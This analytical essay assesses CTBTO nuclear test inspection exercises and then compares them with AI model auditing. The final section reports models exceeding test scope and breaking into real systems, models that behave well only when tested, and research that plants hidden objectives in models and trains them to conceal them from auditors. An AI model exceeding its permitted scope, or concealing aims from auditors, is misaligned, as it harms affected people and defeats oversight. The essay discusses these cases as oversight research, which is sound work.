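Walker is right that some exercises should have an innocent explanation. If every exercise included a hidden explosion, inspectors would learn to expect one and might read too much into an old trailer. Inspectors also need practice with accused states that have secrets unrelated to the accusation.

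Wang has a point about this false lead. Inspectors would expect to see a borehole with control instruments and cable trenches at a test site, and the preparations were for a nuclear test. A team that worked out what the trailer was for would have had no violation to report. Since this was the only full exercise for six years, the scenario left the CTBTO without a full trial of whether its inspectors could recognize a real violation.

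Malcolm Coxhead, the official in charge of drafting the inspection manual, took part in the exercise but did not help design it. He said the controllers had found it harder than expected to create a scenario that was both credible and interesting as a game. The CTBTO could have addressed both objections by running several exercises with different hidden answers, but that was hardly realistic at $6 million each.

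### Gaps in the rules

The exercise also tried out the test manual that stood in for the unfinished draft. The manual marked only a handful of passages as disputed, but it did not cover everything. The inspectors and the Arcanians soon had a heated argument about whether Arcania could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna.

They also did not know whether inspectors who accidentally recorded something outside their mandate would have to delete everything from that mission or only the irrelevant part. If a state could insist on deleting everything, it could use one stray photograph of a secret building to get rid of a whole day's measurements.

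The signatories discussed these problems in Working Group B in August 2009. According to the American cable, which gives one delegation's account, they still disagreed about where an inspected state should send its comments. Iran asked whether the comments should go through the team leader, France wanted them to go straight to the Director-General, and Britain thought it made no difference because the state would argue its case in the Executive Council anyway.

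The exercise also gave the states evidence on other disputed points. Iran's experts believed that analyzing the aftershock data would take at least ten days, a long time in a short inspection. The Secretariat answered that it had taken four or five days in Kazakhstan. Some states had wanted to ban satellite navigation because it would reveal the exact position of sensitive sites, but inspectors used it throughout the exercise without trouble.

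The Secretariat had also learned that the people playing Arcania did not know some of their main obligations under the treaty. Coxhead proposed listing the practical help an inspected state might have to provide, such as transport and a place for the base. The delegations could not agree on which items were duties and which were voluntary, so parts of the text stayed in brackets.

### Generators, toilets and borrowed instruments

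Some of the worst problems involved basic camp equipment. Impurities in the local diesel kept shutting down the modern, computer-controlled generators, which brought the camp to a halt. The simpler Kazakh generators ran without trouble. The electric toilets, called Cinderella, which burned waste, were also unreliable.

States had donated some instruments just before the exercise, so inspectors had to use equipment they did not know well. One was the argon detector from China, which inspectors praised. But late donations make the results harder to interpret, because a poor measurement could be due to the instrument or to the inspector's inexperience with it.

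The end of the inspection was rushed as well. British delegates recalled that the two teams were still reviewing the final document while workers took down the base around them.

### What the evaluators recommended

The evaluation combined the notes of outside experts with surveys and interviews of the participants. To reduce the effect of any one person's bias, the evaluators checked whether these sources agreed. Between October 2008 and January 2009, the wider review collected almost 900 observations, which the Secretariat turned into recommendations. About 50 lessons concerned the draft manual and other documents.

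In May 2009, 60 experts, diplomats and Secretariat staff met in Austria to discuss the lessons. Their report gave priority to detecting radioactive substances, getting equipment to the site and running operations in the field. Detecting radioactive substances had been the exercise's main weakness, since so many of the sample results were invented. The Secretariat began working on this that autumn with a field test in Slovakia, where 51 experts practised sampling xenon and argon.

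The evaluators had less influence over the design of the exercise. When the American delegates asked whether evaluators helped to plan exercises, Silvia Alamo, the head of the Secretariat's evaluation section, admitted that their involvement was not always handled well and needed to start earlier. In Kazakhstan, an evaluator involved from the start might have asked how a scenario without an explosion could show that inspectors could find one.

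The Secretariat put the lessons into an action plan for 2009 to 2013. It covered equipment, logistics, training, procedures and planning, and some things the exercise had not tested. Several states complained that it lacked priorities and a budget, or that nobody had defined what it meant to be ready for an inspection. The plan won general support once its supporters described the dates as targets rather than deadlines. But Working Group B could not agree to endorse the May workshop's recommendations, because Iran and Brazil objected to approving them directly.

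The Secretariat also planned to increase the number of surrogate inspectors from 50 to 100. According to the American diplomats, almost none of the new nominees had experience with nuclear matters or inspections, and the Secretariat was rewriting its request to governments to state the required qualifications more clearly.

The plan called for another large exercise in 2013. In October 2011 the signatories approved a $10.3 million budget for it and scheduled it for 2014, as Scoop (2011) reported.

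## The field exercises in Jordan in 2014 and Namibia in 2026

The scenario in Kazakhstan contained no explosion, so the exercise could not show whether inspectors would miss one. For the second integrated field exercise, in Jordan in 2014, the organizers planted evidence of an underground nuclear test, and the inspectors found it. This is the CTBTO's best result from a full exercise, but it is only one success, and the organizers designed the search to be solvable. The third exercise, in Namibia, ended on 20 November 2026, and its results are not yet public.

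### The accusation against Maridia

The exercise in Jordan ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 in the mountains beside the Dead Sea. Jordan stood in for a fictional state called Maridia, whose neighbour Alluvia accused it of a secret test. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby 2015) describes the exercise from a technical observer's position. In the scenario, monitoring stations recorded an event of magnitude 4 early on 28 October and later detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce. Alluvia's own station also detected the gas. Maridia blamed an earthquake for the tremor and a factory making medical isotopes for the xenon.

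More than 200 experts from 44 countries took part, with 150 tonnes of equipment. Forty of them were inspectors and about 25 played Maridia's officials. The inspection lasted 30 days. The organizers cut its first period from 25 days to ten, and the teams made up some of the lost time by working 12 to 14 hours a day.

Estimates of the cost of the 2014 exercise differ by a factor of two. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, gives $10.3 million, including equipment and services that states donated. Mackby reports that the Secretariat spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million. But Kimball's figure matches the budget that the signatories approved in 2011, so it may leave out these contributions.

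The equipment left for Jordan within the treaty's six-day limit, according to Mackby. This was an improvement on Kazakhstan, where it had left before the fictional event happened. But everyone had known the dates long in advance and the CTBTO had spent four years preparing, so the Jordan exercise did not show how fast the staff could react to a surprise.

### How the organizers faked a nuclear test

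Experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States wrote the scenario. Several of them had worked on real nuclear tests. The United States had stayed away from the 2008 exercise, so its experience was new to the series. Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, led the group. It began work in November 2012 and considered 150 possible locations.

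Gordon MacLeod, the CTBTO official who managed the exercise, said the planners started with the signals that monitoring stations would receive from a real test. They then worked backwards to what inspectors should find on the ground. Some of this evidence was physical:

- The organizers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals.
- They buried pipes, cables and borehole casings for inspectors to find with magnetic and other instruments, as Labak, Sussman and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques*, describe in part.
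- They hid containers of radioactive argon and xenon, and placed iodine-131 in sealed sources for safety.
- They added radioactive gas to some of the samples before the laboratory analyzed them.

The organizers could not dig a cavity as large as one left by a nuclear explosion, so the control team supplied artificial measurements of one. Physics Today's *The search for an underground nuclear test* (2015) reports that the planners also had to assume how deep the imagined explosion had been and how quickly gas would escape.

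The exercise in Jordan tested the laboratory much better than the one in Kazakhstan, where the controllers invented most of the sample results. In Jordan, radioactive gas was added to samples after collection, so the detectors had to measure real radioactivity. But this did not test whether the inspectors could have drawn the gas out of the ground.

Only the control team knew the scenario in advance. The people playing Maridia could therefore protest their innocence without knowing whether they were guilty.

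### From 1,000 square kilometres to one quarry

The inspectors started with satellite images and then flew over the area, looking for new roads, scraped earth and fresh landslides. By 20 November they had marked 29 places of interest, which they called polygons, on their maps. They soon dropped several in the south and concentrated on numbers 18 and 29.

In Polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door in a hillside, with newly laid stones in front of it. The team suspected a tunnel. With Maridia's permission, inspectors sucked air through a tube from behind the door. They later measured gravity on the hill above, because a hollow space underground weakens it slightly. When one inspector wiped a pipe to test for traces of radioactivity, the pipe's cap came off in his hand, and Maridia's representative threatened to bar him from the site for touching things without permission.

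Polygon 29 was an old quarry. Inspectors saw cracked buildings and a pipe with wires coming out of it, and satellite images showed that someone had improved the road since September. When Maridia noticed the inspectors' interest, it declared a restricted-access site there, citing security.

The team wanted to use geoprobes, truck-mounted machines that make holes up to about five metres deep. Maridia said permission would normally take three weeks, but agreed after a few days. On 26 November the inspectors made holes in the quarry, put tubes into them and drew air from the soil into a large balloon overnight. They compressed the air into a tank and took it to a portable laboratory at their base, where tests detected xenon-133, xenon-131m and argon-37.

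A delay of a few days matters because xenon-133 loses half its activity every 5.24 days. By 26 November, 29 days after the supposed explosion, only about 2 percent of it would have been left, and another three days would have removed a third of what remained. Argon-37 has a half-life of 35 days, so more than half of it would have remained. A state that wanted to hide a test could gain a lot by issuing permits slowly, even if it never refused one.

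### Whether the finding was correct

Maridia had an explanation for each piece of evidence. It said the iodine-131 came from a spill during a groundwater study. Iodine-131 decays partly into xenon-131m, so a spill could explain that gas too, but not the xenon-133. Argon-37 was weaker evidence because some occurs naturally in limestone, which is rich in calcium.

The medical isotope factory could explain xenon-133 in the air at a distant monitoring station, but it explained high levels in the soil of one quarry less convincingly. Maridia still denied everything when the two sides signed the document of preliminary findings on 6 December. The inspectors did not say whether Maridia had carried out a test, because the treaty leaves that judgment to governments.

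The inspectors' answer matched the organizers' hidden scenario in that they had found the planted gas in a place where they also found other signs of a test. Physics Today reports that the evidence was not at the tremor's calculated epicentre, which the team had ruled out after its overflights. Gregor Malich, who led the inspectors, explained that such calculations can be imprecise. The team was right not to rely on the epicentre, but ruling out a place from the air would be risky in a real inspection because a deep explosion might leave no visible signs there.

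Published accounts also leave out what the door in polygon 18 was supposed to conceal and whether it was a decoy. The inspectors' first report listed four local seismic events, including one explosion and at least one possible aftershock. The organizers had set off three explosions, but Mackby does not say which ones the team detected.

### Listening for aftershocks in steep country

The terrain caused some of the worst technical problems. The inspection area ran from the Dead Sea, about 420 metres below sea level, to peaks of 1,854 metres, and inspectors had to place seismometers across it quickly.

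*The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network worked. Each station was a group of four sensors spread over about 100 metres. A seismic wave reaches the sensors at slightly different times, and analysts use the differences to work out its direction. The network was designed to record events as small as magnitude −2. Each step on the magnitude scale is a tenfold change in ground motion, so at the same distance such an event moves the ground a millionth as much as the magnitude 4 event that started the inspection.

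The calculation depends on an accurate record of where each sensor stands. If two sensors are 100 metres apart and the recorded position of one is wrong by ten metres, the estimated direction could be wrong by almost six degrees, which is about 500 metres at a distance of five kilometres. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2015) calls reliable and precise information about the network "crucial" for locating events. Height also matters, because a wave travelling at an assumed speed of four kilometres a second needs more than half a second to cover the 2.3 kilometres between the lowest and highest points of the area.

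The Secretariat had tested and improved the system in build-up exercises in Austria and Hungary. Gestermann and colleagues write that the mountains of Jordan still caused "considerable limitations" that those exercises had not led them to expect. Inspectors also had to ask landowners for permission to install equipment, and rodents chewed through cables almost every day, which destroyed some data.

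A network that works in one landscape may perform worse in another. The exercise in Jordan added evidence from a second type of terrain, but a state could carry out a secret test in terrain unlike either.

### An early verdict and later criticism

John Walker, who had led the inspected-state team in Kazakhstan, headed the evaluation in Jordan. The CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), published the day the exercise ended, gives his preliminary verdict that "on its own terms, the exercise has been successful" and that it clearly improved on the 2008 exercise and the three build-up exercises.

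The exercise was meant to test equipment, procedures and teamwork, and to find weaknesses. It could therefore succeed on its own terms even if the team overlooked evidence.

Experts who shared their early impressions with Mackby were also very positive overall, but they listed serious faults. Some inspectors had missed obvious clues. The team took longer than expected to find the iodine-131, collected too few samples and underestimated travel times. A closer look at the available data would have shown that some places it considered were unsuitable for a nuclear test. A camera failed on an early overflight, as did some radiation detectors. The experts thought the staff should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage.

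The shortage of samples was partly due to limited laboratory capacity. The portable laboratories analyzed three to five samples a day, or roughly 100 over the whole period of fieldwork, so collecting many more would have created a queue.

Data handling was also slow. After 2008 the Secretariat had redesigned how inspectors stored and shared data, according to *On-site inspection data flow, information handling and management during IFE14* (2015). But Peter Sankey, a British scientist who helped write the scenario, said during the exercise that the team still needed to upload and process its data faster. Alaa Eldin, Ashimov and colleagues (2026) report in *CTBTO Integrated Field Exercise* that the leader of the inspected-state team struggled to keep up with the data, and that the head of the control team thought inspectors would have benefited from more preparatory exercises.

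These faults are consistent with Walker's assessment, which compared the exercise with earlier ones, because inspectors can be much better than they were in 2008 and still miss obvious clues. But the faults show that the team reached the right answer with less room for error than the CTBTO's announcement suggested. If the organizers had planted fewer clues, the same mistakes might have led the team to miss the test.

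### Whether hiding a test is hopeless

Lassina Zerbo, then the CTBTO's Executive Secretary, made a much broader claim than Walker, saying the exercise had shown that it is "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us".

Malich's own explanation of the techniques is a good argument against this. He told Physics Today that if an underground explosion were perfectly contained, inspectors might find no radioactive material unless they drilled hundreds of metres down into the cavity. They might still detect an aftershock as the cavity collapsed, but that alone would not prove the explosion was nuclear. The exercise in Jordan included no drilling.

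The organizers also chose how much gas had escaped and where, and they used injects to keep the search within the scenario. A government hiding a real test would try to leave fewer clues than the organizers did.

Zerbo could answer that he was speaking about the whole verification system. By 2014 the monitoring stations had detected all three of North Korea's tests, and having to deceive both the stations and the inspectors does make cheating harder. But North Korea announced its tests, so detecting them is weak evidence that the stations would catch a state that tried to muffle a small explosion. If the stations and satellites detected nothing, no government would know where to request an inspection.

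The timing of the claims is another reason for caution. According to Kimball, Zerbo said on 18 November that the exercise and the North Korean detections together proved the organization was ready to detect any type of nuclear test. The inspectors were still in the first period of their search and made the first holes in the quarry eight days later. Such a public claim may help deter cheating, but Zerbo could not have based it on the exercise's result.

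### Twelve years of smaller exercises

The formal review of the Jordan exercise took most of 2015. About 100 experts from 30 countries were due to meet in Israel that April, according to the CTBTO's *On-site inspection workshop in Israel to evaluate IFE14* (2015), and a second meeting was to follow in Vienna. The results were to go into a new action plan by the end of the year.

The Secretariat then tested some of the changes on a smaller scale. In November 2017 it held a table-top exercise on new ways of organizing the inspection team and its field groups, described in the CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Table-Top Exercise*. It ran more small exercises in 2023 and the large build-up exercise in Hungary in 2024. A workshop that autumn collected the lessons for Namibia, according to the CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*.

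After Jordan, MacLeod warned that the CTBTO would need regular exercises to maintain people's skills and make sure they could work as a team. He told Physics Today that about 100 people had been trained and that constant readiness would take 200 to 400. Even if everyone in training at the end of 2025 qualified, the roster would have 236 people, close to the lower end of his range.

### The exercise in Namibia

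The third exercise took place in Namibia's coastal Erongo region. The CTBTO (2025) gave the official dates as 10 October to 20 November 2026. The Namib Times gave a start date of 5 October, which may allow for preparations. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports about 250 experts and about 150 tonnes of equipment, much the same as in Jordan.

Inspectors were to enter Namibia at the port of Walvis Bay and set up their base in the town of Swakopmund, with support from Vienna and a CTBTO centre elsewhere in Austria. The aims were to check existing skills and assess what the Secretariat had developed since 2015.

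Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported in mid-October that teams had started searching about 900 square kilometres for planted sites. The N$150 million in the headline is roughly $8 million to $10 million. If this is the full cost, the Namibia exercise cost less than the Jordan one, but the two figures may not cover the same expenses.

The area included the Khan and Rössing mines and ground naturally rich in uranium. Natural uranium and its decay products give off gamma rays, so a radiation survey would pick them up everywhere. Mines also normally have tunnels, cables, heavy vehicles and explosives. Inspectors would have to decide which of these deserved a closer look, which is useful practice because they would face the same difficulty at many real sites.

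For the Namibia exercise, the organizers planned to use artificial data, without any nuclear material, radiation or explosives, according to the Namib Times. In Jordan they had used radioactive gases and real chemical explosives. Artificial data are safer and easier to control, and they let planners simulate almost any kind of nuclear test, but they make the exercise a weaker test of the detectors.

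By 5 December 2026, 15 days after the Namibia exercise ended, the CTBTO had published no closing statement, findings or evaluation of it. This is not a sign of trouble, since the review of the Jordan exercise took about a year. The exercise showed that the CTBTO can still organize one on this scale. Whether the inspectors found what the organizers had hidden is not yet public.

### What inspectors have practised

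The table follows Summers and Bramnik's comparison of the treaty's 17 techniques across the three exercises. For Namibia, they give only what the Secretariat, in 2025, expected to have available.

| Technique | Kazakhstan 2008 | Jordan 2014 | Availability for Namibia 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position finding | Full | Full | Full |
| Visual observation | Full | Full | Full |
| Still photography | Full | Full | Full |
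| Video | None | Partial | Full |
| Multispectral imaging, including infrared | None | At least partial | Full |
| Gamma radiation measurements | Limited | Full | Full |
| Environmental sampling | Limited | Full | Full |
| Radioactive xenon | None | Full or partial | Full |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or partial | Analysis off site; field equipment in development |
| Aftershock monitoring | Full | Full | Full |
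| Active seismic surveys | None | Partial | Full |
| Magnetic mapping | Partial | At least partial | Full |
| Gravity mapping | None | Full | Full |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Full |
| Electrical conductivity | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Resonance seismometry | None | None | Partial |
| Drilling | None | None | Concept only |

Inspectors used 15 techniques at least partly in 2014, up from nine in 2008. (Mackby counts ten for 2008 and Alaa Eldin and colleagues count eight, depending on what they accept as a proper trial.) The most important additions were techniques for detecting radioactive xenon and argon, because these gases produced the strongest evidence in Jordan. The Secretariat expected to have 14 techniques fully available in Namibia.

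Some of the progress depended on borrowed equipment. For the Jordan exercise, China supplied the argon detector, which was the only portable one in the world. Eleven years later, Summers and Bramnik still listed the field equipment for argon as being in development. Inspectors could send samples to a laboratory elsewhere, and only about 13 percent of the argon-37 would decay during a week's journey. But they would have to wait for the results before deciding where to search next.

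The entries for 2014 may also be less exact than they look. Summers and Bramnik describe magnetic mapping in Jordan as "at least partially played", depending on support from states. The wording is odd for something that had already happened, and it may come from the plan for the exercise.

Drilling is the biggest gap. Alaa Eldin and colleagues say the CTBTO left it out of both earlier exercises because of the cost. They do not consider this a drawback, since inspectors would drill only as a last resort. But drilling would then have to work after every other method had failed, and Malich thought inspectors might need it to investigate a well-contained explosion. The CTBTO could practise drilling separately at a site with a known cavity, without paying for a full exercise.

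### Three exercises in 18 years

The series of exercises gives good evidence of progress in equipment and procedure, but very little evidence of how often inspectors would catch a real violator. Of the two exercises with known results, only the one in Jordan had a nuclear test to find. One success is compatible with a wide range of abilities, since even inspectors who miss half of all hidden tests would have an even chance of succeeding in a single exercise.

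The CTBTO would need 59 successful trials in a row to claim with 95 percent confidence that its inspectors find at least 95 percent of hidden tests. This assumes that the trials are independent, and it follows because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. The three exercises were six and twelve years apart, and at that average pace, 59 exercises would take more than 500 years.

The CTBTO could learn more from each exercise by publishing how many planted clues the inspectors found, how many they missed and how many innocent objects they mistook for evidence. The results for different clues in one exercise are not independent, because the same people search for all of them in the same weather, but the figures would still be more informative than a statement that the exercise succeeded. The CTBTO has not published these figures for any of its full exercises.

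Another limitation is that the host countries were cooperative. Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia all volunteered, arranged permits and wanted the exercise to go well. In Jordan, the government sent gendarmes with the convoys. The people playing Maridia caused delays, but Malich noted that they also provided good logistical support, which a real suspect might not do. No exercise has tested what happens if the inspected state holds up fuel, visas or customs clearance outside the script.

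The organizers still have a good reason to hold full exercises. Oleg Rozhkov, who directs the CTBTO's inspection division, called the Namibia exercise "essential" for reviewing its capabilities as a whole, and the problems in Jordan support his view. The aftershock system had worked in smaller exercises but ran into unexpected trouble when inspectors had to install it in the mountains with limited resources. In the same weeks, a few laboratories had to serve every group that collected samples, and permits for one machine delayed the most important measurement. Separate tests of the seismometers, the laboratories and the negotiators would probably have missed some of these problems.

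This argument justifies full exercises as a way to find faults, which MacLeod described as their main purpose apart from demonstrating that inspections can work. The exercises still do not measure how often inspectors are right. To measure that, the CTBTO would need to run many smaller searches with different hidden answers, including some with nothing to find, and publish the scores.

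## How AI model auditors are chosen and tested today

AI researchers have run thousands of small searches with different hidden answers, which the CTBTO cannot do. In each, one team plants a flaw in an AI model, and someone who does not know what it is tries to find it. The organizations that audit real models do not have to pass such a test before they start. The companies that build the models mostly choose their own auditors and decide how much the auditors may see.

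### What an audit examines

In an AI model audit, people outside the developer check whether a model has the safety properties the developer claims. They can study the model's behaviour, its internal workings, the records of its training and use, and the developer's argument that it is safe.

Behaviour is the easiest to study, because the auditor only has to give the model tasks and read the results. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to find an upper limit to what the model could do. It did not find one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks.

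To study a model's internal workings, an auditor needs its weights (the numbers set during training) or at least its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). The auditor can search the activations for patterns linked to a concept, or alter them and see how the answers change. Companies guard the weights closely because anyone with a copy can run the model.

Records can reveal things that no test of the current model would. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found these in August, while gathering material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. The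 company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The developer combines this evidence into an argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. An auditor can examine each claim and then ask whether together they support the conclusion.

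| Access | What the auditor can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How the model behaves in the auditor's tests | How it would behave in situations nobody tried |
| Weights and activations | Signs of behaviour that the answers do not show | What the internal patterns mean |
| Training data and logs | Where a behaviour came from and what the model has already done | Anything the developer did not record or hand over |
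| The developer's safety argument | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the developer described the evidence correctly |

### Who audits models now

Several governments have institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. In the United States, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

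*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the prominent independent evaluator METR, describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's terms differ from one job to the next. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and could test the model for ten business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. Anthropic could then edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

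In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much more access. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the METR staff publish.

SE Gyges argued a month earlier, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that such an arrangement could not work because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor.

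METR's record partly answers the first objection. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly reported that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, so its ties to the company have not kept it from criticizing Anthropic in public. The other two objections are harder to answer. Six people cannot read 481 million transcripts, so they must rely on automated searches, and one of these had already missed an incident. Their access also depends on a voluntary commitment by the company they are checking.

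Private firms do some of the work too. Companies hire contractors to build tests, and accountancy firms are starting to offer AI audits.

An auditor can also cause harm, so it has to be able to contain a model as well as find its flaws. One outside partner had built all the tests in which Anthropic found its four incidents. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In July 2026, the UK institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model did things outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access as standard in these tests.

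### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its comments did not change METR's conclusions.

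The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because training had made them safe or safeguards would stop them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. They may not agree with Anthropic for long, since each new generation of models tends to be more capable.

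The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, the reviewers had nothing to compare the internal report with, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its argument, but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence accurately.

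More testing might not have settled the matter. In a March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) disagreed with the company mainly over models that detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves well only in tests, more tests of the same kind would add little. Anthropic's August report lists this problem among its limitations.

METR had far more access when it reviewed another section of the same report, which covers the risk that AI will automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This challenge, based on extensive non-public data, is more specific than any the misalignment reviewers could make.

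Readers cannot check most of that evidence, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was not allowed to discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR's conclusions depend heavily on its judgment, and outsiders have to decide whether to trust that judgment.

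### No licence to audit a model

There is no internationally recognized licence for people who audit AI models. The closest thing is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, but it covers audits of AI management systems rather than models. It sets requirements for the bodies that certify these systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern an organization's use of AI (ISO, 2025).

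Some of ISO/IEC 42006 would also suit model auditors. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) has clauses on conflicts of interest, liability, technical competence and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) explains that certifiers needed specific competence criteria because the market is new. BSI, Britain's standards body, offers AI audits itself and says elsewhere that the "Big Four" accountancy firms are understood to be launching similar programmes.

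A certifier of management systems might check that a company has a procedure for testing its models, that someone is responsible for it and that staff follow it. A company could pass even if its tests missed a dangerous flaw in a model. ISO/IEC 17025, the testing standard that the CTBTO's radionuclide laboratories have to meet, fits a model auditor's work more closely.

The White House has made the lack of a licence more pressing. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced AI. Its four commitments had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration agreed on them. Each company will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external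 auditor*.

The commitments listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, set no qualifications for these auditors, no minimum level of access, no duty to publish the findings and no deadline for finishing the audits. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, so they may have to hire auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check the controls against.

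The administration has also prepared a framework for vetting advanced models before release. It might contain requirements for the people who do the vetting, but outsiders cannot check because the White House does not plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

### Searching for planted flaws

Studies in which researchers plant a flaw in a model are the nearest thing AI auditing has to the CTBTO's laboratory proficiency tests. In an early one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

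Three of the four teams found the hidden aim by studying the model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training data. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data, which suggests access matters a great deal. But four attempts on a single model are too few to measure how good auditors are. Even if all the teams had had the same access, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent.

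Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained two of the versions on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved that way.

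Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the search too easy. The researchers therefore trained all 56 not to reveal it, using a stronger method for half of them.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could write instructions for the target model and hold conversations with it. After producing about 25,000 tokens, or pieces of words, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI program counted the attempt as a success if any guess was correct. The agent made 16 attempts on each model, or 896 with each set of tools.

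| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 percent |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 percent |
| A second AI writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6 percent |
| A second AI sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2 percent |
| A second AI writes plain text for the model to continue | 58.0 percent |
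| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3 percent |

The three most successful methods take the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned what not to reveal. When the agent used these methods without the second AI, it succeeded only about 35 percent of the time, no more often than with chat alone. The second AI helped by producing many different prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool turned up useful evidence, the agent could still fail because it used the tool too little, could not separate signal from noise, or did not form a good hypothesis from the evidence. Certifying an auditor's tools would therefore reveal little about the auditor's ability.

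Access to the model's internal workings helped less than the 2025 study might suggest. Tools that use this access raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models trained on documents with the weaker method of concealment. They made almost no difference on the models trained on conversations. The two studies may still be consistent, because the teams in 2025 could also search the training data and the agent could not. The agent's best tools required control over the exact text the model receives, which an auditor with an ordinary chat account would not have.

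The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw and which behaviour the agent was looking for. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents, but the tool was much less useful on models trained on conversations. Using chat alone, the agent recognized a model with a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but one that deferred too much to its users in only 17. With Petri's results, it recognized the animal-welfare model in 37 attempts and the deferential one in 41. An auditor's overall grade could therefore change with the choice of flaws, even if the auditor's skill stayed the same.

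AuditBench's scoring was generous, because the agent could be wrong nine times out of ten and still succeed, and every model had something to find. The CTBTO's laboratories, by contrast, lose marks for reporting a radionuclide that is not in the sample. An auditor who raised ten alarms about every model might score well on AuditBench but be useless to a government that had to decide which alarm to act on.

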